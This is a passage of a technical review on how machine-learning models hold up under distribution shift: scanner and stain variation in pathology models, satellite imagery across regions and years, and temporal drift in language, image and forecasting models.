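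However, later training can make up for weak features. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* tested models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours. One of the three models that best combined accuracy and robustness was built on CTransPath, a less robust foundation model. The study also found UNI2-h more robust to staining variation than Virchow2, whereas de Jong and colleagues ranked them in the opposite order, so a single ranking does not hold for every kind of variation.

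### The same slides on different scanners

Hospitals differ in staining, scanners and patients, so comparing them mixes these effects. Thiringer and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect by scanning 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five devices. They tested 13 pathology models and an older network trained on ordinary photographs, using classifiers that predicted tumour grade and three routine biomarkers.

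The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks patients, stayed largely the same across scanners, but calibration changed, so the same slide could receive a different probability on a different device. None of the models was reliably robust, and robustness did not simply increase with data size, model size or release date. Models trained on both images and text had the most diverse data and seemed more robust, but they were not among the best at the prediction tasks.

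A simple calculation suggests why a new scanner can worsen a classifier's calibration without changing how it ranks patients. A linear classifier gives a tile with features h the score w·h + b. If the new scanner adds roughly the same offset δ to the features of every tile, every score changes by w·δ, so the patients stay in the same order but their probabilities change. A change of 0.8 in the score turns a probability of 40 percent into 60 percent, which could move a patient across a treatment threshold. Training on two scanners can make the classifier insensitive to the offset between them, but a third scanner may have a different one.

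Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) found some support for this view in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. When they plotted one model's features for the same tissue imaged on seven scanners, the clouds of points for each scanner had similar shapes but different positions.

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six devices and predicted from each scan whether the tumour had a mutation in the gene EGFR. To measure how much the predictions for each specimen varied, they divided the standard deviation of its six scores by the absolute value of their average.

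They also tested a fix called ScanGen, which adds a small network between the frozen model and the classifier. The network is trained to produce similar features for the same specimen on different scanners and dissimilar features for different specimens on the same scanner. They trained it on 54 specimens and tested it on 224 others.

| Model | Variation before | Variation after | Area under ROC curve before | Area under ROC curve after |
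|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

The exact sizes of these reductions need some caution because a few specimens may affect them strongly. A borderline specimen has an average score near zero, and dividing by it can produce a very large number. Agreement improved as the researchers trained on more types of scanner, up to about five, but pairing two similar Leica scanners helped little.

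### Prostate biopsies from one hospital

Models can also pick up features specific to a single slide. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at the same Dutch hospital. The models had to grade each tile by its Gleason pattern, which describes how abnormal the glands look. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

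A nearest-neighbour classifier was 71.5 to 79.6 percent accurate when it learned from other tiles on the same slide, but only 47.2 to 59.7 percent accurate when it learned from the other eight slides. (The paper lists a gap of 20.2 points for Virchow2, but the accuracies it reports, 71.8 and 47.2 percent, differ by 24.6.) Based on the paper's tile counts, always answering "pattern 4" would be about 46 percent accurate on average, so four of the seven models were barely more accurate than that on a new slide.

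This drop might come from differences in staining between slides or from real differences between patients' tumours, but it cannot come from differences between hospitals. Nine slides are too few to separate the two possible causes. HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy on new slides and also made it easiest to identify which slide a tile came from. A model can therefore recognise a tile's source and still generalise.

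### Fine-tuning on matched scans

Two 2026 studies changed the foundation models themselves. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Their paper does not explain the method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a similar repair, called SPECTRA, in full. It works as follows:

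1. Take two PLISM images of the same tissue with different combinations of stain and scanner.
2. Choose 900 locations and cut out the tile at each location in both images.
3. For each tile in the first image, train the model to pick out the matching tile from the 900 in the second.

All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model cannot use the signature to find the match and has to rely on the tissue. The training needs no diagnoses and updates only small added components, which have less than 5 percent as many parameters as the model.

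The table gives the average PathoROB index for the five models that both studies report in detail.

| Model | Before | After, Filiot and colleagues | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA trained on only 50 slide images, yet it raised UNI2-h above the score that Virchow2 had reached with 3.1 million slides. This suggests that the kind of variety in the data matters more here than the amount of data. Unlike an ordinary archive, matched scans show the same tissue with different signatures, so the model can learn which differences to ignore.

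SPECTRA used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which somewhat inflates its gains on that benchmark. Other tests support a real improvement. The models found the matching tile more often on combinations that included a stain or scanner absent from training, and their accuracy across stains rose from 56–83 percent to 88–93 percent. The average area under the ROC curve on 38 slide-level tasks rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038.

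Calibration error rose for four of the seven models. On one set of TCGA tiles, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The models may have stopped using hospital signatures that had helped them on TCGA, or they may have lost useful information about the tissue. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Neither study tested whether the repaired models lead to more accurate diagnoses in a hospital.

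A lighter approach corrects the foundation model's features without changing the model itself. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, estimate a scanner's effect on one region from other regions of the same slide and correct for it. Across two models and five scanners, this reduced the distance between the features of different scans of the same tissue by 16.3 to 38.5 percent. Filiot and colleagues' results suggest a limit to such corrections. In the model they examined layer by layer, fine-tuning made features more consistent across scanners well before the final layer, and they concluded that adjusting only the output can remove only part of the shift.

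## Satellite images across regions and years

A model that maps land use or poverty from satellite images has to work in new years and new places, often at the same time. The ground changes, as when a field becomes a housing estate, and a school in Niger may look very different from one in Norway. A new satellite sensor can also change how an image looks, much as a new scanner changes the image of a tissue slide.

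### How satellite images differ from web photographs

Most web photographs show things from the side, at close range and in ordinary colour. A satellite image of a building shows mostly its roof. One pixel covers less than a metre of ground in some satellite collections and 30 metres in others. Many satellites also record infrared and other bands that ordinary cameras do not.

CLIP learns from captioned images, but satellite archives usually store images with coordinates and dates rather than captions. Web pretraining therefore probably includes few overhead views and almost no data from spectral bands beyond red, green and blue. This fits the 2021 Stanford report's observation that zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images.

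Recent studies usually train at least a new final layer on labelled satellite images, and general image models then do well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, models pretrained on everyday photographs averaged 83.9 percent across four satellite datasets. Their features are evidently useful for overhead views, even though few such views appeared in pretraining.

### FMoW-WILDS

The standard test of change across years and regions is FMoW-WILDS, part of the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020). A model sees a colour satellite image and has to choose among 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. The data are split by year:

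| Set | Years | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2002–2012 | 76,863 |
| Validation, same period | 2002–2012 | 11,483 |
| Test, same period | 2002–2012 | 11,327 |
| Validation, later period | 2013–2015 | 19,915 |
| Test, later period | 2016–2017 | 22,108 |

(*WILDS* also writes these periods as 2002–2013, 2013–2016 and 2016–2018, with the final year of each left out, which may explain why later papers describe the split differently.)

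Every set includes all five regions, but no location appears in both training and testing. The main score is the lowest regional accuracy on the later test images. The table gives results for a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Accuracy (%) | Same period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 |
| The Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 |
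| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 |
| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 |

A shortage of African training images cannot explain this pattern by itself. The model did better in Africa than in Europe on images from the training years. Oceania has even fewer training images than Africa but no comparable drop. *WILDS* suggests that buildings in Oceania look more like those in regions with plenty of data, and that Africa may have changed more over the period.

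Africa also has a different mix of buildings, with many more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than elsewhere. *WILDS* found no similarly large difference in label frequencies between the earlier and later images as a whole. A change within Africa might not show up in either comparison, so label shift may still account for part of the drop. New sensors are a less likely cause, because accuracy declined gradually rather than falling sharply after a new satellite began operating in 2014.

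To check whether the later images were simply harder, the researchers replaced half of the training set with images from 2013 onwards and kept the set the same size.

| Training images | Later period, all regions (%) | 2017 only (%) | Later period, worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 53.0 | 48.1 | 32.3 |
| Half before 2013, half later | 57.4 | 54.3 | 48.6 |

Training on recent images raised accuracy in the worst region by 16.3 points. This means much of the original drop came from the shift rather than the difficulty of the images. Three algorithms designed for robustness, including group DRO, did no better than ordinary training. However, they used years as the groups, so this result provides little evidence about methods that balance regions.

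### PovertyMap

PovertyMap, also from *WILDS*, tests models on countries that are missing from the training data. The models estimate a place's wealth from satellite images, which could help direct aid where surveys are rare. Most African countries go at least four years between national surveys of consumption or wealth.

The data cover 19,669 villages and urban areas in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Each image has seven Landsat bands and an eighth channel for the brightness of lights at night. From each image, a model predicts an index of household assets based on surveys. It is trained on 13 or 14 countries and tested on four or five others, and this is repeated for five different splits of the countries.

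The score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, calculated separately for urban and rural places. The main result is the lower of the two. Cities are generally richer than villages, so with a single correlation for all places, a model could score well by recognising cities, even if it could not tell a richer village from a poorer one.

*WILDS* compared the usual training set with one of the same size drawn from all 23 countries:

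| Correlation in the test countries | Trained on other countries | Trained on all countries |
|---|---|---|
| All places | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Urban places | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Rural places | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The overall drop is 0.05, but the drop in rural areas is much larger. Night lights may be part of the reason, since many villages have almost none. But removing the night-light channel made rural predictions worse, so it still provides useful information.

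### Pretraining and last-layer retraining on FMoW-WILDS

FMoW-WILDS combines a change in years with uneven performance across regions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to test whether pretraining and last-layer retraining correct different errors, as their rule of thumb about extrapolation and bias predicts. The experiment had four parts:

1. They trained 100 ResNet-50 networks from scratch on random portions of the reference data, from a quarter of the images to all of them. These networks set the baseline for effective robustness, here measured with worst-region accuracy on the later images.
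2. To test pretraining, they started from a CLIP ResNet-50, trained a new final layer and then fine-tuned the whole network.
3. To test the correction for bias, they retrained only the final layer of a network on data balanced across groups.
4. They then applied both methods to the same network.

Each method gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave more than either did alone. The researchers also listed the images that each method corrected, meaning those that the baseline often got wrong and the new model usually got right, averaged over 64 runs. The two lists overlapped little, and the combined method corrected most of the images on both lists.

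Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps with the later years, while last-layer retraining helps with the imbalance between regions. The results fit this account but don't establish it. If each method independently corrected 10 percent of the baseline's errors, only 1 percent of the errors would be corrected by both, even if neither method's corrections depended on year or region. CLIP's ResNet-50 also has a slightly different design from the standard one, which could account for some of the benefit credited to pretraining.

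The *WILDS* results make a clean separation even harder. On images from the training years, the worst region was only 1.4 points below the average, and a larger gap appeared only when the years changed. A better test would apply each method to both periods and report every region separately. Pretraining should reduce the drop between periods in every region if it mainly helps with time, while most of the gains from last-layer retraining should be in Africa if it mainly helps with regional bias.

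The methods complement each other, and a developer can add last-layer retraining to a pretrained model with little compute.

### Giving the model a location

Satellite images usually come with coordinates, which most of these models ignore. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) feed the coordinates to a location encoder, a second network that turns latitude and longitude into a list of features. The best versions of their method build on GeoCLIP, an encoder pretrained to match Flickr photographs with their locations.

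During training, the location features also have to predict a broader group, such as the continent. The total loss is

L = L_task + 0.2 × L_group

where L_task measures errors on the main task and L_group measures errors in predicting the group. Places on either side of a continental border can still have similar features, which a simple label for each continent would not allow. The model no longer needs the group labels after training.

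The table compares several ways of combining the image and the location. PovertyMap scores are the lower of the urban and rural correlations.

| Method | FMoW, all regions (%) | FMoW, worst region (%) | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 67.1 | 47.6 | 0.45 |
| Location features added, no group prediction | 66.0 | 52.8 | 0.53 |
| Location features added, with group prediction | 66.2 | 52.0 | 0.54 |
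| Location rescales the image features | 66.9 | 51.7 | 0.57 |
| Location weights a separate final layer for each group | 66.6 | 55.8 | 0.46 |

The image-only model was about 15 points better in the worst region than the one in *WILDS*. But its average was also higher by almost as much, so the worst region was still 19.5 points below that average, compared with 20.7 in *WILDS*. The best method of using location reduced this gap to 10.8 points.

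Adding the pretrained location features brought much of the gain on both datasets, and training them to predict the group made little further difference. The method that worked best on FMoW-WILDS barely helped on PovertyMap. A developer with a new task would not know which version to choose, so the best score on each dataset probably overstates what to expect.

### Measuring the distance between countries

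Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, try to predict how well a model will transfer from one country to another before anyone trains it. Their measure uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two collections:

1. Take the images from both countries and calculate the cost of matching each possible pair. The cost is λ × (difference between the images) + (1 − λ) × (difference between the locations), where λ sets the importance of each part.
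2. Match the two collections so that the total cost is as low as possible.
3. Use that cost as the distance between the countries.

The test of the measure used 152,196 FMoW-WILDS images from 25 countries and ignored their dates. For each pair of countries, it compared a model trained abroad with one trained locally. If the local model scores 60 percent and the foreign one 45, the loss is 15/60, or 25 percent of the local score.

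| Basis of the distance | Rank correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| Kilometres between locations | 0.24 |
| Image features from an ImageNet model | 0.46 |
| Location features from SatCLIP | 0.49 |
| Location features from GeoCLIP | 0.65 |
| Image features and GeoCLIP together | 0.62 |

Geographic distance is a poor predictor of how well a model transfers. GeoCLIP's features predicted the loss better than the satellite images did, although GeoCLIP learned from ordinary photographs and uses only coordinates here. SatCLIP, which learned from satellite images, did worse. GeoCLIP may capture differences in buildings and settlements that matter for land use. But a linear fit to its distances explained only 41 percent of the variation in losses, so the measure is more useful for deciding where to collect data than for certifying a model in a new country.

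### Do models pretrained on satellite images do better?

If web data include too few overhead views, pretraining on satellite images should help. Developers have built dozens of geospatial foundation models on this principle, and some evidence supports it. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) introduces five environmental tasks with data from around the world and finds that pretraining tends to make models more robust when labelled data are limited.

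The benefit does not seem to include a smaller drop under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* cites a drop of 15 to 20 percent for eight satellite-image models. That figure comes from Doerksen and Kerner's *EarthShift*, a May 2026 benchmark with 11 tasks and shifts in place, time, sensor, scale and data source. The drop was similar across model sizes, designs and fine-tuning methods, and even models trained only on the task were about as robust. No model was best on more than two of the five types of shift.

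This is the best evidence so far against a general advantage for satellite pretraining, but it does not settle whether such pretraining helps when only the region changes. *RSPDBench* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind usually change several things at once, which makes it hard to find the cause of a failure.

Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2026) found in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* that recent methods designed to handle new domains performed weakly across regions. Ordinary training on top of CLIP, which is pretrained on web data, did better than the best of them.

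### Confidence under cloud, noise and blur

A model that fails in a new place does less damage if its confidence also falls, because a person can then check the cases it is unsure about. *Beyond Accuracy*, from August 2026, tests whether confidence falls with accuracy in 16 models: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one with random features. The researchers froze each model, trained a final layer on clean images, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

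They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If a model is 90 percent confident about every image but right about only 60 percent of them, its ECE is 0.30.

| | Pretrained on satellite images | Pretrained on everyday photographs |
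|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| ECE on clean images | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| ECE under cloud, level 3 | 0.400 | 0.241 |

Average accuracy across all 16 models fell from 84 percent on clean images to 34 percent under level-3 cloud. The satellite models were no more accurate than the others on damaged images, and their calibration error was larger for all three types of damage at every level. A standard correction, fitted on clean images, left their expected calibration error (ECE) under cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403. As the damage worsened, discarding the least confident tenth of predictions stopped improving accuracy.

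The satellite models' features changed less when the images were damaged, which may have kept their confidence high. But the two groups of models also differ in design and training. Models for everyday photographs are often trained on blurred and recoloured images, while many satellite models are trained mainly on cropped and flipped ones, so the difference cannot be attributed to the pretraining images alone. The study also did not vary the region or year, so it is only indirect evidence that a model would be overconfident in an unfamiliar country.

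Confidence can still reveal a drop in accuracy across a whole batch of images. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's outputs to estimate the chance that each prediction is correct, then tests whether the average is lower on new, unlabelled data. On FMoW-WILDS, this detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 percent. The method depends on those estimates staying reliable after the shift, but confidence became unreliable under heavy cloud.

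### When the same building has different uses

If a model does poorly in a new country only because it has seen too few images from there, training it on enough of them should solve the problem. Errors are harder to fix when similar-looking buildings serve different purposes in different countries.

This is concept shift, as with the two hospitals that defined pneumonia differently. Suppose that long buildings with metal roofs are schools 80 percent of the time in one country and warehouses 80 percent of the time in another. If there are equal numbers of these buildings from each country, a model that cannot tell the countries apart misclassifies half of them, however many images it trains on. If the model is also given the country as an input and is trained on labels from both, its error falls to 20 percent.

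*WILDS* raises a similar possibility for PovertyMap. Metal roofs are a sign of wealth in Kenya and Uganda, where poorer households more often have thatch, but they might be a sign of poverty elsewhere. The benchmark does not measure how often such reversals happen.

The results suggest that conflicting signs, where the same image feature indicates wealth in one country and poverty in another, are not the main cause of the drop in new countries. Training on all 23 countries raised the rural correlation from 0.46 to 0.60, about the same as in the countries that the usual model had trained on, even though the network received no country labels. Either the same features rarely have opposite meanings, or the network can identify the country from the soil, vegetation and layout of the villages. The lack of training data from the new countries therefore explains the drop well. But a correlation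 of 0.60 accounts for only 36 percent of the variation in rural wealth, and conflicting signs could be responsible for some of the rest.

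## Text, facts and images that change over time

Developers cannot collect next year's data before using a model on it, as they can with satellite images from a new country. The resulting problem is usually called temporal drift, a term that covers three different changes.

New inputs appear, such as words, products and hairstyles. "Novichok", the name of a nerve agent, became common in English-language news only after a poisoning in 2018. The rest of the language stayed much the same, so this is mostly covariate shift.

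Facts also change, as when a country elects a new prime minister. This is called concept shift. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives a subtler example from arXiv, a server for scientific preprints. "Neural network attack" was once a popular keyword in computer security but gradually became more common in machine learning, so the most likely category for a title containing it changed.

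Finally, the proportions of classes change, as in label shift. If machine learning papers become more common and physics papers rarer, a classifier trained on the old mixture has the wrong base rates.

COVID-19 added a word to the language, changed the answers to many questions about public health, and changed what a typical picture of a mask looks like. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) found in *TiC-CLIP* that web images of masks shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones.

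### What past data cannot contain

Suppose two candidates stand in an election next month. Data collected today are the same whoever wins, so a model trained on them predicts the same winner in both cases and is wrong in one. If the favourite has a 60 percent chance of winning, the lowest possible error is 40 percent, as with the two hospitals that defined pneumonia differently. More polls might justify a more confident forecast, but they can't include the result.

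Past data do show how long things tend to last. If a fraction h of football clubs change their coach each year, and the changes are independent, the coach named in the training data is still in the job after t years with probability

(1 − h)^t

With h at 20 percent, the chance that the old name is still correct is 80 percent after one year and 51 percent after three. For a post with a 1 percent chance of changing hands each year, it is still 97 percent after three years. A model could learn such rates from decades of past changes and use them to identify when a coach's name needs checking, even though it would not have the new name.

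### Measurements from 2021 to 2023

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained language models with 287 million parameters on pairs of equally large text collections. One collection in each pair ended in September 2017, and the other included text from 2018 and 2019. They tested both models on other text from 2018 and 2019 and measured perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step.

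| Test text from 2018–2019 | Perplexity, newer training text | Perplexity, older training text | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3 |
| Larger news collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9 |

The gap widened as the test text became more recent, and it grew faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle. On newly common words in the first news collection, the older model's perplexity was 110, about five times its overall perplexity.

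A larger model, with 448 million parameters, had lower perplexity, but its performance on newer text worsened just as fast. The increase in size is small by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about scale. The election argument is stronger because it applies to a model of any size.

*Wild-Time* tested models on school portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and preprint titles that were more recent than their training data. Performance fell by an average of 20 percent on the later data, and none of the 12 alternatives to ordinary training that Yao and colleagues tried closed the gap. But they included only datasets with a substantial drop, so 20 percent is not the typical drop from using an older model.

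Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data end in 2020, with similar models trained on newer data. OpenAI's models were about 8 percent worse at matching web images with captions from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. They were only about 1 percent worse on average at recognising ImageNet categories, but about 4 percent worse for motor vehicles. Most everyday objects seem to change slowly enough for a model a year or two out of date to recognise them.

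The standard shifted test sets did not reveal this ageing. On those, OpenAI's models looked slightly more robust than the newer ones.

### Learning new data without forgetting old data

Continuing to train a model as new data arrive can keep it current, but it can also reduce the model's performance on earlier text, because the updates change weights that hold what the model learned from that text. Replay reduces this forgetting by mixing old data into each update, which leaves room for less new data when the training budget is fixed.

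Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, measured the trade-off on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated them on each later month in turn. The table compares three policies by how much higher their perplexity was than that of a single model trained on all 114 months together. (Some figures are negative because the updated models trained on twice as much text in total as the single model.)

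| Increase in perplexity (%) | New data only | Half new, half old | Equal share from every month so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | 8.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Web pages from the current month | −1.1 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Web pages from later months | 15.6 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| Current Stack Overflow answers (programming) | 4.6 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Current PyTorch documentation | −0.2 | 3.3 | 12.6 |
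| Current answers to maths questions | 3.0 | −0.8 | −2.5 |
| Current NumPy documentation | 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Replaying old data nearly eliminated forgetting on general web pages. It also improved performance on mathematics and on NumPy, an older programming library that appears most in the earlier collections. But it hurt performance on Stack Overflow and PyTorch. PyTorch is a programming library released in 2016, and pages from before then displaced useful ones. A single mixture of old and new data for the whole web is therefore a compromise between subjects that change at different speeds.

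Forgetting mattered less for facts on Wikipedia. Models trained only on new data remained competitive even on facts that had not changed, perhaps because later web pages repeat them.

Continued training also takes much less compute than starting again. A model updated with half old data and a learning rate that shrank over the months roughly matched a series of seven models retrained from scratch about every two years, using less than 40 percent of the compute. But no policy helped much on later months, where perplexity was 16 to 18 percent higher in every case.

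### Accuracy by years since the cutoff

A forgetting curve shows how a model's accuracy changes with the time since its training data end. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, calculate it from a grid of results. Let M(i, j) be the accuracy on data from year j of a model trained on everything up to year i. The curve at a gap of ℓ years is

F(ℓ) = the average of M(i, i + ℓ) over all cutoffs i

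For example, F(10) averages the 1950 model's accuracy on 1960 data, the 1951 model's accuracy on 1961 data, and so on.

The paper's test with the longest time span uses American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, which the models classify as male or female. It compares 12 networks trained from scratch with nine pretrained ones, including CLIP and DINOv3, for which only a new final layer was trained. The table gives the range within each group.

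| Type of model | Average loss on later years (points) | Average accuracy on later years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 12.3–13.9 | 74.7–79.0 |
| ResNets | 12.3–13.9 | 75.0–76.1 |
| Simple networks with no built-in image structure | 7.1–12.7 | 62.3–73.0 |
| Vision transformers trained from scratch | 8.0–10.1 | 60.3–66.1 |
| Frozen pretrained models | 7.9–10.4 | 57.9–70.6 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the details that best separate the classes in one period are the first to stop being useful, and that pretrained models rely on coarser features that stay useful for longer. However, the convolutional networks whose accuracy fell the most were still the most accurate on later years, so a developer who chose a model for its smaller drop would get more errors.

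Results also differed widely between cutoffs, which the averages don't show. With training data up to 1944, the pretrained family lost the most accuracy, 21.4 points, compared with 16.7 for the convolutional networks. With training data up to 1978, every family was more accurate on later years than on 1978. Portraits from the 1970s may be harder to classify, for example because more young men had long hair.

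The far end of the forgetting curve is particularly hard to interpret. The data span just over a century, so only models with cutoffs in the first few years can be tested at a gap of 100 years. Those models had very few training photographs, and most did no better than guessing even on photographs from their own period, so their poor accuracy a century later is weak evidence of forgetting.

Most models lost only about 3 points of area under the ROC curve when they assigned later preprints to seven fields. All these models used pretrained language encoders, which had already learned much of the later vocabulary. Pretraining can therefore make a task look stable over time if the pretraining data includes text from the test period.

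### Forecasting on live data

Time-series models forecast quantities such as river flow or visits to a web page. A fixed benchmark tests them on past data, some of which may have been in their pretraining. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead collects each forecast before the outcome occurs and scores it afterwards.

Chronos-2 ranked first among the shared models in three fixed benchmarks but near the bottom in the live one. The comparison used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards forecasts that give high probability to values near the outcome. The live test also ranked models by the error of a single best guess, and those rankings were quite different. The table gives average ranks among 12 methods over about a month of data from ten sources.

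| Model | Rank on probability forecasts (CRPS) | Rank on single best guesses (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 2.30 | 4.70 |
| Toto-1.0 | 2.95 | 10.70 |
| Chronos-2 | 7.25 | 3.80 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 9.20 | 3.30 |

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to drift, but the live benchmark also uses different data from the fixed benchmarks, so the rankings might have reversed without any drift. The scoring could matter too, because if a method supplies only a single number, the benchmark treats that forecast as completely certain, which usually worsens the CRPS. If this happened to Chronos-2 or TimesFM-2.5, it would explain why they did well on one measure and badly on the other.

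The weekly results also agree poorly with the monthly ones. Over four consecutive weeks, Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and two other models each had the best CRPS at some point. A model's rank on past data is therefore probably a poor guide to its rank next month.

### Outdated facts inside language models

A language model may show internal signs that a fact is out of date and still give the old answer. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year.

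They recorded each model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, as it began its answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier like the new final layer in last-layer retraining, to predict from these activations whether the fact had changed, and tested it on facts not used in its training.

A model's knowledge can become outdated only after its training cutoff, so a probe could score well just by detecting a recent year in the question. In a controlled test using only questions about years after the cutoff, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.94–0.98 to 0.83–0.95. Methods designed to detect uncertainty or falsehood averaged at most 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

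A model can have no record of a change that happened after its stated training cutoff, unless some of its training text was newer than that. The probe must be picking up signs that a change is likely, such as the type of post or the time that has passed. Even in the controlled test, a question about 2026 is more likely to have a new answer than one about 2023.

Elbadry and colleagues also asked pairs of models the same questions, choosing models whose cutoffs fell on either side of a change. The probe for the older model gave the higher score with a probability of 0.975 to 0.998. This difference can't come from the wording of the questions, but it might arise because each model compares the year in the question with its own cutoff.

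The models contained the signal but made little use of it in choosing an answer. When the researchers removed the direction that carried the signal from Llama-2's activations, none of 300 answers changed. In three other models, between 4 and 9 percent did. Strengthening the signal made outdated names less likely in all five models tested. A developer could also read the signal with a probe and have the system check the answer.

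Checking only uncertain answers would miss many errors. Elbadry and colleagues examined cases in which the model named someone who had left the post before the model's cutoff. A screen that flagged the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55 percent of these errors on average. On changed facts, Llama-2's wrong answers more often named someone who had never held the post than someone who had left it.

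### Do skills age as facts do?

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found no decline in accuracy after the cutoff on questions based on theorems from mathematics and physics papers. They used a language model to write the 1,643 questions, each of which required several steps of reasoning. Across eight models, accuracy averaged 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after the cutoff than on those from earlier papers.

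They then removed words from the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. The table compares this test with the physics part of the reasoning test.

| Change after the cutoff (points) | Reasoning questions | Fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The test has about 2,000 missing words, so drops of this size could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for another collection of papers, where three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points on fill-in questions.

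A natural interpretation is that skills last longer than facts. A new theorem may need only familiar techniques, while the exact words of a new abstract are new information. Some of Zhang and colleagues' other results fit this. Rewriting questions about recent events reduced the decline for GPT-4o-mini only from 7.6 to 5.0 points, since it still had to know what had happened. (For GPT-4, the decline disappeared.)

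Zhang and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They argue that fill-in questions let a model recall text it has memorised, and that rewriting makes this harder. In a test on 40 papers known to be in a model's training data, a method that traces answers to training documents ranked the right paper first for 77.5 percent of fill-in questions but only 17.5 percent of generated ones. On this view, scores on fill-in questions decline because the model loses the unfair advantage of memorisation, and the lack of a decline on reasoning questions does not show that skills never become outdated.

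The two interpretations are compatible. But 26 months of papers is a short period, and mathematics is an unusually stable subject because old theorems remain true. Skills that depend on changing conventions can become outdated faster. Someone who learned an old version of PyTorch may reason well and still write code that no longer runs.

### Search and retrieval

Retrieval gives a model current documents along with the question, so it can read the answer instead of remembering it. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this reading step on 10,000 questions about news from 2009. A model trained on data up to the end of 2008 and one trained on data up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions about office holders asked without an article, models with older training data did substantially worse.

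Supplying the article removed the older model's disadvantage, but both models still made many reading errors. Current models read much better, but the researchers also made the task easier by choosing the right article in advance. A real system has to decide when to search, find a current page and recognise that it is current.

The decision to search can be the weakest step. If a system searched only when the uncertainty screen flagged an answer, it would search for 45 percent of the outdated names described above. Suppose it then found a current page 90 percent of the time and read it correctly 90 percent of the time. It would correct

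0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.36

or 36 percent of those errors. Searching every time would raise this to 81 percent, at a higher cost. Elbadry and colleagues report that using their probe to decide when to search gave comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but they give no figures.

Li and colleagues note that new collections of web pages can still contain outdated information. A page downloaded yesterday may name a coach who left three years ago, so the system has to work out when the text was written and whether a later source contradicts it.

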